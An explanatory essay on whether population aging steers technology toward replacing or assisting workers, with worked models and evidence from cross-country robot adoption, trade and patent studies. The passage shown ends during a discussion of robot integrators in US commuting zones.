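# Population aging and whether AI is developed to replace workers or to assist them

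## What do aging, automation and augmentation mean?

Population aging is a rise in the share of older people in a population. It happens when births fall and people live longer, which leaves fewer people of prime working age for each older person. Economists have long studied how aging affects growth and pensions. More recently, they have studied whether it leads employers who run short of workers to buy machines to replace them, and whether inventors then build more such machines. The same questions now apply to software, because AI can do a good deal of office work.

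In 2014 the United States had 8.4 industrial robots for every thousand industrial workers, while Japan had 13.8, Germany 17.1 and South Korea 19.7, according to *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021). Acemoglu and Restrepo propose that the gap exists largely because the other three countries are aging faster. Better computer chips alone would not explain it, since American factories should then have been near the top.

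The latest figures put the four countries in the same order. For 2025 the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, counted 1,066 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in South Korea, 469 in Germany, 452 in Japan and 323 in the United States, as the trade magazine Interempresas reported in *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania*. China had 193, after a rise of 147% in five years. These numbers can't be used to measure growth since 2014, because the earlier figures also spread the robots over workers in mining, construction and utilities. Comparisons between consecutive years can mislead too. The federation's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* put South Korea at 1,220 for 2024. Korean factories are unlikely to have scrapped an eighth of their robots in a year, so a revised count of robots or employees is a more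 likely reason for the drop. The wide gaps between countries are more reliable than the exact values, or than the order of Germany and Japan, which were only three robots per 10,000 employees apart in the figures for 2024.

### How fast countries are aging

Demographers usually measure aging with the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 and over per 100 people aged 15 to 64. The figures below come from the OECD's *Demographic old-age to working-age ratio*, which starts working age at 20 and so gives somewhat higher numbers. The underlying data are from *World Population Prospects 2024*, the current edition of the United Nations estimates.

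People aged 65 and over per 100 people aged 20 to 64:

| | 1994 | 2024 | 2054 (projection) | 2084 (projection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 22.6 | 54.9 | 80.0 | 81.6 |
| Germany | 24.1 | 39.8 | 59.7 | 58.8 |
| United States | 21.0 | 30.8 | 42.9 | 52.7 |
| South Korea | 9.0 | 29.3 | 84.5 | 122.0 |
| China | 10.1 | 23.1 | 64.2 | 115.9 |

South Korea, the country with the most robots per worker, was still slightly younger than the United States on this measure in 2024. The shares of people aged 65 and over are also close, at 18.9% in the United States in 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (2026), and 20.3% in South Korea, according to the Korean news outlet fnnews (2026). So the level of aging cannot explain the gap in robots, but its speed might. South Korea's ratio more than tripled in thirty years while the American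 one rose by less than half, and over the next thirty the UN expects South Korea to add 55 points and the United States 12. Expected aging matters because a robot lasts about twelve years, and a firm that buys one has to consider the workers it could hire over that period. For this reason Acemoglu and Restrepo measured aging from 1990 to its expected level in 2025, although their robot data stop in 2014.

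The projections are less certain than they look in a table. Everyone who will be over 65 in 2054 is already an adult, but some of the people who will be in their twenties then have not yet been born, and migration is hard to predict. For Germany in 2050, the EU's statistical office projects a ratio 8 points below the UN's.

An older workforce is also different from a smaller one. The OECD expects the population aged 20 to 64 to fall by more than 30% in Japan and more than 35% in South Korea between 2024 and 2064. China's working-age population peaked around 2015, according to *Aging Economies and AI Adoption* (Nguyen, 2026), a study for the International Monetary Fund. In Australia, the OECD expects this group to grow by about 20%, giving employers more people to choose from, even as the old-age ratio rises from 30 to 45 by 2054. A workforce can also shrink without aging if people of all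 ages emigrate in equal proportion.

Studies of aging and technology measure aging differently. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55, and they checked that neither the size of the population nor its slower growth accounts for their results. Nguyen uses the old-age dependency ratio. A 60-year-old therefore counts as old in Acemoglu and Restrepo's robot study but as working-age in Nguyen's IMF study. Neither ratio measures employment. Our World in Data warns in *Old-age dependency ratio* (2024) that many people under 65 are outside the labor force and many over 65 are still in it.

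The choice of measure matters because the two changes create different shortages. When the whole workforce shrinks, every kind of worker becomes harder to find. When its age mix shifts toward older workers, employers run short of people for physical production work, which, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo, the middle-aged do better than the old. A 60-year-old may be slower than a 40-year-old on an assembly line but just as good at processing insurance claims, so a finding based on the age mix in factories may not apply to offices.

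### One job and the tools that change it

Economists who study automation divide jobs into tasks, which are units of work that an employer can assign either to a person or to a machine. A hospital nurse's shift contains dozens of tasks, such as taking blood pressure, giving drugs, noticing that a patient has got worse, writing the handover note, and explaining to a family what happens next. Automation is technology that lets machines or software do tasks people did before. Augmentation is technology that makes people more productive at the tasks they keep, or that creates new tasks for them.

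Suppose a hospital buys software that listens at the bedside and drafts the nurse's notes. The software automates note-writing, but whether it augments or automates the nurse's job as a whole depends on how the hospital uses the time saved. If the nurse spends that time with patients, the software has made the rest of the job more productive. If the hospital instead gives each nurse two more patients and stops filling vacancies, the software has replaced nurses.

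The design of an AI tool matters as well as how it is used. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, imagine different AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One guides an untrained person through a repair so closely that, as its makers would boast, "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it. Another takes a trained mechanic's photographs, field notes and diagnostic data, asks for more information, and recommends which tests to run. An airline might buy either one to keep its planes reliable at low cost. A person must still do the repair with the first tool, so the number of jobs might hardly change, but that tool makes years of training worth much less, while the second makes the training worth more. Similarly, a hospital alarm could give an aide a list of steps to follow, like the first tool, or show a nurse which readings look suspicious, like the second.

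Technology that augments workers is not always good for them. If a technology lets each nurse care for twice as many patients and the number of patients stays the same, the hospital needs half the nurses. Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types: those that augment labor, augment capital, automate, level differences in expertise, or create new tasks. They consider only the last type unambiguously good for workers.

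They also argue that AI will more often be useful as a collaborator than as a replacement, because a tool that works alone has to be nearly flawless, while one that assists, like a doctor's stethoscope, can be useful despite being far from infallible. This seems right for a tool that makes frequent mistakes, but less so for a reliable one. The software is an assistant if the nurse has to correct every third note, but if the notes are reliably right, the hospital can stop asking a nurse to check them, and software it bought to assist becomes a replacement without being redesigned.

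### What happens to the demand for labor

*New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes two opposing effects of automation on the demand for labor. The displacement effect lowers demand when machines take over tasks, and the productivity effect raises it when cheaper production expands output. The labor share, the fraction of national or industry income that goes to workers, can move differently from both employment and pay.

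In an invented example, a home-nursing agency takes in $10 million a year. It pays $7 million to its staff, so its labor share is 70%, and the other $3 million goes to the owners of its buildings, vehicles and other capital. The agency then buys software for $400,000 to do paperwork that used to cost it $1 million in wages.

- At the old volume of work, the wage bill falls from $7 million to $6 million. This is the displacement effect.
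- Total costs are now $9.4 million, and competition brings prices down by the same 6%.
- If lower prices bring in 20% more work, and all costs grow in proportion, the wage bill rises to $7.2 million. The productivity effect has outweighed the displacement effect.
- If they bring in only 10% more work, the wage bill is $6.6 million, and the agency's demand for labor has fallen.

In both outcomes the labor share drops to about 64%, because wages are now $6 million out of every $9.4 million. Workers as a group can earn more than before and still receive a smaller fraction of the income. The agency needs about 17% more work just to bring the wage bill back to where it began, which is a lot to ask of a 6% price cut. A tool that replaces people and saves little money is therefore more likely to reduce the demand for labor than one that saves a great deal. (The example leaves out what customers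 do with the money they save. Some of it pays for workers in other industries.)

In a 2019 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Acemoglu and Restrepo present a model in which automation always lowers the labor share and new tasks always raise it. These results follow from how the model defines automation and new tasks, and a falling labor share does not prove that automation caused the fall. Using industry data, they attribute the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement of workers (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

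### How researchers tell automation from augmentation

Researchers cannot directly observe whether a machine replaces workers or assists them, so they rely on indirect signs. These are fairly good for factory equipment, because customs offices record machines by type, and industrial robots have had their own trade code since 1996. Acemoglu and Restrepo count robots, numerically controlled machines, automatic welding machines and automatic looms as automation. Their comparison group, technologies that mostly assist workers, includes manual machine tools, non-automatic machines and computers. The known errors in the trade data are mostly bookkeeping problems. Some robots pass through a country on their way elsewhere, so Acemoglu and Restrepo dropped Luxembourg from the import data. Nigeria appeared to export robots at a hundred times the rate of other countries, almost certainly because shipments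 were recorded under the wrong code. Import records also miss robots made domestically, which are most of the robots used in Japan.

AI causes a deeper problem for this method. A hospital that subscribes to note-writing software imports no machine, so customs records don't show the purchase. The computers that run the software belong to a category that the robot study classed as assisting workers. That was sensible for the years the study covers, but the same hardware can now run programs that replace workers as well as programs that assist them.

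Patents bring researchers closer to what the inventor intended. Acemoglu and Restrepo counted the patents in the US patent office's class for industrial robots, number 901, along with others that refer to it. They also searched patent abstracts for robot-related words. Other economists compare the wording of patents with job descriptions. They count an invention as automation if it matches what workers do, and as augmentation if it matches what an occupation produces. But a patent describes what an invention can do, and some inventions never reach a workplace. Developers also keep many software methods secret instead of patenting them.

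Firms' own accounts are closer to actual use. Nguyen used a language model to read firms' descriptions of their new processes in a World Bank survey of 89,380 firms in 144 countries. The model identified 1,656 firms that had adopted AI, automation or robotics, but only 221 of them explicitly mentioned AI or machine learning, so results for the larger group are mostly about other kinds of automation. Nguyen describes all these firms as adopters of labor-saving technology. The method's main weakness for the present question is that it does not separate firms that replace workers from firms that assist them. A firm that reports a new AI system for customer service counts as an adopter whether it dismissed half its agents or gave all of them a better search tool.

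Two further methods apply only to AI. One is to sort logs of conversations with AI systems by whether the user hands over a whole task or works on it with the system step by step. The logs are direct evidence of how people use AI, but they don't show what happens after the conversation. A nurse who hands over an entire note looks like an example of automation even if the hospital keeps every nurse, and an accountant who works through a tax return with the system looks like an example of augmentation even if a colleague used to do that return. Each log also covers only one developer's customers, who may differ from other developers' customers.

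Exposure scores cover the whole economy. Human raters or language models review each occupation's listed tasks and judge how much of the work AI could do or assist with. Because the scores don't separate automation from augmentation, a high score may mean that an occupation is about to shrink or that its workers are about to become more productive. The scores also measure potential rather than adoption, and they become outdated quickly, since a rating based on 2023 models understates what 2026 models can do.

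### From scarce workers to political influence

These definitions describe a chain of cause and effect from population aging to politics. Aging makes workers scarce. This scarcity directs invention toward technology that replaces them, as predicted by the theory of directed technical change, in which prices and market sizes determine what kinds of technology people invent. Replacing workers weakens their bargaining power, meaning their ability to get better pay or terms because employers would lose by refusing. People who matter less to the economy then lose political influence.

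Each step can fail even if the others hold. An aging country may not run short of workers if immigrants arrive or people retire later. Employers who do run short can move production abroad or look for tools that make their current staff more productive. Machines that fill vacancies don't displace anyone, and the remaining workers may be in a strong position because they are few. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, robots that a country develops because its own population is aging never lower wages there, but they can lower wages in younger countries that import them. Researchers have decades of robot counts for testing whether scarcity leads to automation, but much less evidence on whether automation makes people lose political influence. Politicians in aging democracies court retirees, so people can have such influence without working.

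## Why would a shortage of workers steer invention toward replacing them?

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks argued that when labor or capital becomes relatively expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. He wanted to explain why so many inventions saved labor and so few saved capital, as wireless did by removing the need for cables. In Europe, capital had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, which made labor relatively expensive. Hicks called inventions that respond to such price changes "induced" and all others "autonomous", and he saw no reason why autonomous inventions should save labor more often than capital. Forty years later, in *Los resortes del crecimiento económico*, he gave little importance to the chapter containing this argument and had moved away from its basic ideas, although other economists were still building on them.

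In 1962, the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk argued that 19th-century American manufacturers had more reason than British ones to replace workers with machines, because workers were scarcer in the United States. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu 2010) describes similar arguments by Robert Allen and Mark Elvin. Allen traces the Industrial Revolution mainly to Britain's high wages. The spinning jenny, the water frame and the carding machine all reduced the labor needed to make cotton, and they spread quickly in Britain but slowly in France and India, where labor was cheaper. Elvin suggests that Chinese producers gave up a sophisticated 14th-century wheel for spinning hemp because labor was too cheap and plentiful for the wheel to be profitable. These cases are better evidence that wages affect the adoption of machines than that they affect invention, since French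 and Indian producers were deciding whether to buy machines that already existed.

A higher wage steers research toward saving labor because it raises the value of each hour of work that research can save. This is true even though a firm gains as much from saving a dollar on steel as from saving a dollar on wages. *The Simple Microeconomics of Induced Innovation* models an innovator who divides spending among several research activities to get the largest saving in costs, net of what the research costs. Suppose one project would save 10,000 hours of work and another would save 10,000 hours of machine time, for the same research budget. If both kinds of hour cost $20, each project is worth $200,000. If the wage rises to $24, the project that saves labor is worth $240,000 and the other is still worth $200,000, so saving labor now gives a better return on research.

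This answer assumes that the firm keeps using the same amount of labor. When workers are scarce, there are also fewer hours of labor to save and fewer people to use a new tool. Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* calls these opposing forces the price effect, which encourages inventions that use scarce inputs, and the market size effect, which encourages inventions that use abundant ones. The strength of each effect depends on how easily firms can substitute one input for another. An economist therefore can't predict the direction of invention from scarcity alone and has to specify what the new technology does.

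### A model of aging and automation

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, machines take over tasks from workers. Middle-aged workers (a group that includes the young) do production tasks, which need physical effort and dexterity, while older workers do support tasks. This strict split is a simplification, since real workers lose manual productivity gradually. Every industry needs both kinds of task, but some rely more on production than others. Machines can do some production tasks, depending on what engineers have invented so far, but no support tasks.

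When a machine is able to do a task, the firm compares its cost with the cost of a worker. The proportional saving from using the machine is

π = (1/(1−ζ)) × [1 − (A·P/W)^(1−ζ)]

where

- W is the wage of a middle-aged production worker;
- P is the price of renting a machine;
- A is the productivity of a worker relative to a machine;
- ζ (zeta) is the elasticity of substitution between production tasks, which measures how easily a firm can use more of one task and less of another when their costs change.

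The firm automates if π is above zero, which happens when W/A, the labor cost of the work one machine does, is higher than P.

Suppose a worker and a machine are equally productive (A = 1), ζ is 0.5, and a machine costs $20 an hour.

| Hourly wage | Saving from automation | Does the firm automate? |
|---|---|---|
| $18 | −11% | No |
| $20.50 | 2.5% | Yes |
| $24 | 17% | Yes |
| $30 | 37% | Yes |

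At a wage of $24, saving $4 is a 16.7% saving. The formula gives 17.4% because the firm can also shift somewhat toward the tasks that have become cheaper. If workers were 25% more productive than machines (A = 1.25), automation would not save money until the wage passed $25.

In the model, aging works by changing W. As middle-aged workers become scarcer, competition for them raises their wage, while the wage of older workers falls as they become more plentiful. If the production wage rises from $18 to $24, firms start to use machines that were already available but unprofitable at the lower wage.

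The production wage also affects how much automation technology is developed. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, one company in each industry owns the automation technology and sells the equipment that contains it, and its profit grows with the industry's sales. Extending automation to more tasks lowers the industry's costs and prices, which attracts customers from other industries. Each extension costs more to develop than the last, so the company stops when the next one would not earn back its cost. When the production wage is higher, automating each task saves more money, so the company extends automation to more tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo predict the strongest response in industries that employ many middle-aged workers and have tasks that are easy to automate, so economists can test the theory by comparing industries as well as countries.

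Two features of the model limit how far it applies to offices. First, aging makes support workers cheaper, so if software could do their tasks, the same reasoning implies that aging would make such software less worth buying or inventing. Second, wages in the model depend on the age mix of the workforce, not its size. Aging would therefore encourage office automation only if office workers became scarce relative to others, and an equal fall in the number of middle-aged and older workers would not be enough.

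A shortage of workers makes the most difference when people and machines cost about the same, as they do near the $20 threshold in the example. But if software can do an hour of office work for $1, a firm gains by using it whether the wage is $18 or $24.

### Why the same machine can raise wages in one country and lower them in another

Once firms adopt a machine, the production wage can rise or fall. At a wage of $20.50, the machine saves 2.5%. Firms use it anyway, but such a small saving creates little new work to replace the tasks workers lose. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that when the saving is below a certain level, the displacement effect outweighs the productivity effect and automation lowers the production wage. In the model, older workers always gain from automation, because cheaper production raises demand for their support tasks, which machines don't perform.

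This is consistent with their other result, that automation never lowers wages in a country that develops it because of its own aging, because the two results compare wages with different starting points. Suppose scarcity raises the wage from $20 to $26, and the machines invented in response bring it back down to $23. Production workers then earn less than they would have without the machines, but more than they did before the population aged. The machines cannot push the wage below $20, because the higher wage made them worth inventing.

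Workers in a younger country lack this protection. Acemoglu and Restrepo extend the model to a world in which some countries age faster, develop automation earlier and export it. When a younger country imports the machines, no shortage has raised its wages first. If the wage there is $21, a $20 machine saves firms about 5%, enough for them to buy it but perhaps too little for workers to benefit. Aging in South Korea or Germany could therefore reduce the pay of factory workers in countries where such workers are still plentiful.

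Hicks was less sure that induced inventions are safe for the workers of the country that makes them. When wages rise, people looking for ways to save labor may find a method that would have been profitable even at the old wage, had anyone known about it. *The Theory of Wages* calls these the only inventions really dangerous to labor's real income. Hicks expected them to be a small share of inventions, and thought a general fall in real wages was likely only when invention reaches a large field that has long been slow to change its methods. Even then, he expected the fall to be temporary, because higher profits would increase saving and investment, and the added capital would raise wages again.

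Acemoglu and Restrepo's model assumes that inventors were already making the most profitable choice before the population aged, which rules out Hicks's dangerous case. The assumption seems reasonable for car factories, where engineers have looked for ways to save labor for a century, but it is more doubtful for work that nobody knew how to automate until recently.

### Tools that make workers more productive

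A shortage of production workers might also encourage labor-augmenting technology, which raises A in the model. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that aging has an ambiguous effect on this technology.

A tool that cuts the hours a factory needs by 10% is worth $500,000 a year if the factory's production wage bill is $5 million. If a shortage of workers raises the wage bill to $6 million, the tool is worth $600,000. The wage bill rises when production tasks are hard to substitute for one another (ζ below 1), because the factory then has to keep most of its workers at the higher wage. But the higher wage also makes automation attractive. If the factory automates a third of the work, the wage bill drops to $4 million and the tool is worth only $400,000. Automation competes with tools that assist workers, so the model alone cannot predict whether aging will lead to more such tools or fewer.

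In the model, aging always encourages automation, but it encourages technology that assists workers only when the higher cost of labor has a larger effect than the loss of tasks to machines. A shortage of workers may therefore not be enough by itself to produce such technology.

### When scarcity discourages invention

Acemoglu asks the same question about new technology in general, not only automation. In the model, an inventor chooses how far to advance a technology, θ, to maximize G(L, θ) − C(θ), where G is what the economy produces with L workers and C is the cost of developing the technology. The inventor stops when one more advance would add no more to G than it costs. Whether a shortage of workers encourages invention then depends on how an advance changes the marginal product of labor, which is the extra output from one more worker.

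- If advances lower the marginal product of labor, Acemoglu calls the technology strongly labor saving. Each advance is worth more when workers are few, so scarcity encourages invention.
- If advances raise the marginal product of labor, the technology is strongly labor complementary. Each advance is worth less when workers are few, so scarcity discourages invention.

The effect of a worker shortage on invention depends on the sign of ∂²G/∂L∂θ, which measures both how a technological advance changes the value of a worker and how an extra worker changes the value of an advance.

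Suppose the number of assembly workers in a country falls from 100,000 to 80,000 and their hourly wage rises from $24 to $26. A robot that costs $20 an hour now saves $6 on each hour of work instead of $4. The most that robots could save across all these jobs rises from $400,000 to $480,000 an hour, even though there are fewer jobs to automate. Meanwhile, a company that sells these workers $1,000 headsets with repair instructions, one per worker, loses a fifth of its market.

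Hicks called an invention "labor saving" if it helped capital more than labor, so a labor-saving invention could still raise wages. Acemoglu uses the term more strictly, for inventions that lower the value of an additional worker, at least at first. A shortage of workers therefore speeds up technical progress only if that progress tends to hurt workers when it arrives.

Most standard models of economic growth assume that better technology makes workers more valuable, and they predict that scarce labor slows invention. Two centuries of rising wages seem to support that assumption, as Acemoglu acknowledges. But past inventions may have raised wages a great deal even if the next one, at the margin, lowers them. The effect can also change over time and differ between industries. The machines of the 18th and 19th centuries may have been strongly labor saving, as the Luddites feared, even if today's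 technology is not. Whether AI is strongly labor saving is an open question, and the answer may differ between a system that closes insurance claims and one that helps an engineer find faults.

*Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version of the theory, in which the response to a shortage of younger workers can be strong enough to raise a country's total GDP. In this version, a fall in their number first reduces GDP in proportion to their share of income. If they earn 40% of GDP, losing 10% of them reduces GDP by 4%. Technology then offsets some, all or more than all of the loss, depending on the ratio of two elasticities. The first measures how quickly automation lowers the marginal product of younger workers, and the second measures how quickly further automation runs into diminishing returns. In this example, GDP ends up 2% lower if the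 ratio is one half and 2% higher if it is 1.5.

In the model, losing workers can make an economy larger, even though firms could have automated anyway. Inventors capture only part of the benefit of what they invent, so they invent too little, and a shortage of workers pushes them closer to the level that would be best for the economy. Investment can also grow while the workforce shrinks, because automation raises the return on capital. In older models, a smaller workforce leads to less investment because each machine needs people to work with it.

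### Weaker demand for inventions and fewer new firms

Aging may also reduce the total amount of invention. In *Innovation in an Aging Economy*, Lehr (2023) compared American commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, between 1980 and 2010. Young people move to places with good jobs, so they could appear to cause innovation when they only follow it. Lehr therefore used birth records going back to 1900 to predict how old each area's workforce would have been if nobody had moved. Each one-percentage-point fall in the share of 25- to 44-year-olds in the working-age population came with a fall of about 0.2 points in the share of workers in research jobs and about 0.1 fewer patents per 1,000 workers (counting widely cited patents more heavily).

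Lehr concludes that research employment fell because demand for inventions had weakened. About 89% of the fall came from people of any given age becoming less likely to work in research, so any advantage young people have in research explains little of it. Older workers have fewer years in which to benefit from learning a new technology, and in the 1990s those aged 55 and over were about 15 percentage points less likely to use a computer at work than those aged 25 to 29. Aging among foreign customers had a similar effect. Research employment fell in American areas whose industries exported to aging countries, but not in areas that imported from them.

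There is fairly good evidence that aging reduces research locally, but the size of the effect for the whole country is uncertain. Without the birth records, the estimated effect on research jobs is about a ninth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some research may also have moved from older areas to younger ones rather than disappearing, so Lehr warns against multiplying the local estimate by the national change in age. The share of 25- to 44-year-olds fell by 13 percentage points between 1990 and 2010, and multiplying the estimate by that fall would imply an implausibly large loss of research jobs.

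Lehr's finding is compatible with the automation model, because Lehr counts inventions of every kind, while Acemoglu and Restrepo make predictions about automation. An aging country might invent less overall but devote a larger share of its effort to replacing workers. This would be bad for workers, who would be displaced without as many of the new products and tasks that could raise demand for their labor.

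New firms also bring technology into workplaces, and places with older workforces have fewer of them. In *Misallocative Growth*, Engbom (2024) studied 68 local labor markets in Sweden from 1986 to 2018. A 1% rise in the share of the workforce younger than 45 increased firm creation by 1.21% and moves between employers by 0.99%. By these estimates, aging would account for about half of the 25% fall in firm creation over the period.

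As in Lehr's study, the change affects people of every age. Engbom argues that older workers have had more time to find a job that suits them, so they give up more if they leave it to join a new company or start their own. With fewer new firms, old ones last longer, and younger workers also have time to find jobs that suit them. Output is higher for a while because people are in the right jobs, but new technologies arrive more slowly. In the model, raising the retirement age from 65 to 67 reduces annual growth in output per worker by a further 0.06 percentage points. The model has no physical capital, and therefore no robots, and it cannot show whether the technologies that still arrive replace workers or assist them.

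### Cheaper capital

Aging could also increase automation without a shortage of workers, by making it cheaper to borrow money for machines. People who expect a long retirement save more, and plentiful savings lower interest rates. The World Economic Forum's *Demographics and technology explain secular stagnation and more* (2019) links low birth rates, longer lives and the retirement of the baby boomers to the fall in the natural interest rate, which is roughly the rate that keeps an economy at full employment with stable prices.

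Interest rates affect the cost of robots because a firm pays for them in advance. A $100,000 robot that lasts twelve years costs about $11,300 a year to finance at 5% interest and $9,500 at 2%. If the cost of the $20 machine in the earlier example fell by the same 16%, to $16.80, a firm paying a wage of $18 would save about 7% by automating, where it previously had no reason to. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model excludes this effect by holding the rental price of machines fixed. In real data, an aging country could buy more robots because workers are scarcer or because interest rates are lower.

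Aging countries might buy more robots because workers are scarce or because high savings make capital cheap. Savings flow across borders, so cheap capital from Japanese savers also lowers the cost of robots in Texas. Cheap capital therefore explains differences between countries less well. Low interest rates also make all equipment cheaper, including tools that need a worker to operate them. If aging countries buy more robots but no more manual machine tools, a shortage of workers is the more likely cause.

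## Do countries that age faster use and invent more robots?

Countries that age faster use more robots, and they also export and patent more of them. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 60 countries between 1993 and 2014, using robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). In the half that was aging faster, the average rose from 0.9 to 5.1 robots per thousand industrial workers. In the other half, it rose from 0.4 to 1.9.

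Fast-aging countries also differ from the rest in income, schooling and region, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the equation

annual change in robots per thousand workers = β × aging + controls + error

where aging is the change in the ratio of older to middle-aged people between 1990 and 2025. The controls are a country's region and its income per person, population, schooling and age mix at the start. They divided by the number of industrial workers in 1990 throughout, so a country could not appear to automate just because its factories laid people off.

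The estimate of β is 0.73. The aging ratio rises by 0.51 in Germany and 0.28 in the United States, a difference rounded in the paper to 0.2. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.73 gives 0.15 extra robots per thousand workers a year in Germany, or about three over the whole period, which is half the gap in robot adoption between the two countries. A 10-point rise in the ratio goes with about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers over the period, while the average country added about three.

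Aging by itself accounts for about 35% of the variation between countries, which leaves room for other causes. IFR points to South Korea's electronics and car industries, the two largest customers for robots. South Korea was both aging fastest and adding the most robots, so it could have produced the result almost alone. Acemoglu and Restrepo tried several ways of limiting its influence, and the relationship remained, though some of the estimates were smaller. They left out Japan, the best-known example of an aging country with many robots, because IFR changed what it counted as a robot there in 2000.

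The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the study, summarized in NBER's *Automation Can Be a Response to an Aging Workforce* (2018), put it at 0.9 robots per 10 points of aging and attributed a quarter of the gap between Germany and the United States to demographics. The published version attributes half the gap to aging, or about 80% if countries with larger manufacturing sectors count for more. MIT News' *Study: As a population gets older, automation accelerates* gives only the 80% figure.

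### Does aging cause the increase in robots?

Robots could also affect a country's age mix, for instance if automated factories attract young immigrants. To help separate cause from correlation, Acemoglu and Restrepo, like Lehr, predicted aging from past births, in their case birth rates from 1950 to 1984. Economists call birth rates used this way an instrumental variable. They are useful here because people deciding whether to have children in those years were not responding to later robot adoption. The estimate hardly changed, rising from 0.73 to 0.78.

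This method works only if past birth rates predict aging well. Economists check this with the first-stage F-statistic and often treat a value below 10 as a warning, because a weak prediction can make the final estimate unreliable. The F-statistic is 19 for all 60 countries but only about 8 for the 31 OECD countries, most of which are rich. A test that remains valid with weak predictions still rejects zero effect in the OECD (p = 0.03). When Acemoglu and Restrepo replaced the seven birth rates with a single number, the fall in births between 1960 and 1980, the OECD prediction became strong and the estimated effect grew somewhat. The OECD result is therefore probably real, although it comes from only 31 countries.

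For this method to work, birth rates must also affect robots only through the age of the population. Parents with fewer children may invest more in each child's schooling, and mothers may do more paid work. The relationship holds when Acemoglu and Restrepo control for both changes, so neither explains it. It also holds when they control for union bargaining, employment protection and labor taxes. They did not control for savings in the same way, so a separate test is needed to rule out cheap capital, which aging countries may have, as an explanation.

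The timing supports the view that aging causes robot adoption. Aging between 1990 and 2015 predicts robot adoption after 1993, and so does the aging that forecasters expected between 2015 and 2025, by about the same amount per point of aging. Aging between 1950 and 1990 does not predict it. If some lasting national trait, such as a strong engineering tradition, produced both small families and many robots, this earlier aging should probably have predicted robot adoption too.

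Acemoglu and Restrepo also ran a harder test, which compares each country with itself. They split the data into 1993–2005 and 2005–2014 and asked whether robots increased faster in the period when a country aged faster. This removes the influence of anything about a country that stayed the same, including its institutions. The estimates were similar in size but less precise. Most were statistically significant only at the 10% level, and one of the OECD estimates was not significant even at that level. This imprecision is expected with two observations per country, but it means most of the evidence still comes from differences between countries.

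### What aging countries buy, sell and patent

Robot counts show where firms use automation. To study whether aging encourages invention, Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at exports and patents. Companies often sell new machinery abroad, so exports give a rough idea of where it was developed. They measured robots as a share of a country's trade in intermediate goods (the equipment and materials that firms use in production), and robot patents as a share of all the patents its inventors received in the United States. Using shares keeps a country from looking more automated just because it trades or patents more of everything.

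| | Countries | Variation between countries that aging accounts for | Part of the gap between Germany and the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in use | 60 | 35% | half |
| Robot imports | 129 | over 20% | half |
| Robot exports | 103 | about 50% | all |
| Robot patents | 69 | 35% | half |

The export result is the strongest. It includes Japan, and the test that allows for weak predictions clearly rejects a zero effect. For imports and patents in the full set of countries, the same test cannot rule out zero with the usual controls (p = 0.22 and p = 0.13). The patent result is firmer within the OECD, where birth rates predict aging well. Exports are an imperfect measure of invention, because a country can build robots to somebody else's design, but a country whose companies both export and patent more robots is probably inventing more of them.

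Across the full set of countries, aging also raised the import shares of numerically controlled machines, automatic welding machines, automatic machine tools, and weaving and knitting machines, but not of automatic conveyors. It did not raise the shares of manual machine tools, computers, tractors, vending machines or laundry machines. Exports followed the same pattern, with instruments for regulating and control the one exception among the automation technologies. Aging was also associated with a higher share of automation patents under all eight definitions of automation that Acemoglu and Restrepo tried. Patents in computers, software, nanotechnology and pharmaceuticals had either no relationship with aging or a negative one.

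A shortage of workers explains this pattern better than cheap capital, which would have encouraged purchases of manual tools and computers too. Demand from older customers is also an unlikely cause, since a population that wanted more automated services should have imported more vending machines.

### What the missing effect on other tools means

The evidence suggests that aging did not shift trade or patents toward the particular tools that Acemoglu and Restrepo chose for comparison. It does not establish that aging has no effect on augmentation in general.

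A manual welding machine isn't automated, but it wasn't designed to help older welders either. A company that wanted to keep its older workers might buy lifting aids, adjustable workbenches or better lighting, none of which has its own category in the comparison. Customs records also don't show new tasks for people. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that computers help people with some tasks and take over others. Aging could have increased one use and reduced the other without changing how many computers a country bought.

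The figures are shares, so an aging country may also have bought more manual tools in total if its other purchases grew equally fast. Some estimates, especially those for the OECD, are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory makes no clear prediction about tools that assist workers, so finding no effect is only a weak test of it.

The finding counts against the optimistic view that employers short of workers will look as hard for ways to make the remaining ones more productive as for ways to replace them. If employers had done so, two decades of trade in ordinary industrial tools would probably show some sign of it.

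### Evidence from within the United States

Comparing areas within one country avoids many problems of comparing nations, since firms in Ohio and Arizona borrow in the same financial market and follow the same federal laws. Nobody had counted robots by area, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used the locations of robot integrators, which are companies that install, program and maintain robots. Integrators tend to set up near their customers. About a fifth of the 722 commuting zones in the data had at least one integrator.

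A 10-point rise in the aging ratio between 1990 and 2015 made a zone about 6.5 percentage points more likely to have an integrator. Without the birth-rate method, the estimated increase is only about 1.5 points and barely distinguishable from zero. Lehr's study of American research jobs had a similar discrepancy. Migration is a plausible reason for both, because young people move to thriving places and keep them young, which hides the effect of aging. Still, the two estimates differ about fourfold, so the size of the local effect is doubtful. Whether a zone has an integrator is also a crude measure of its robot use, because a zone with one small installer counts the same as a zone with fifty, and installers can serve factories elsewhere.

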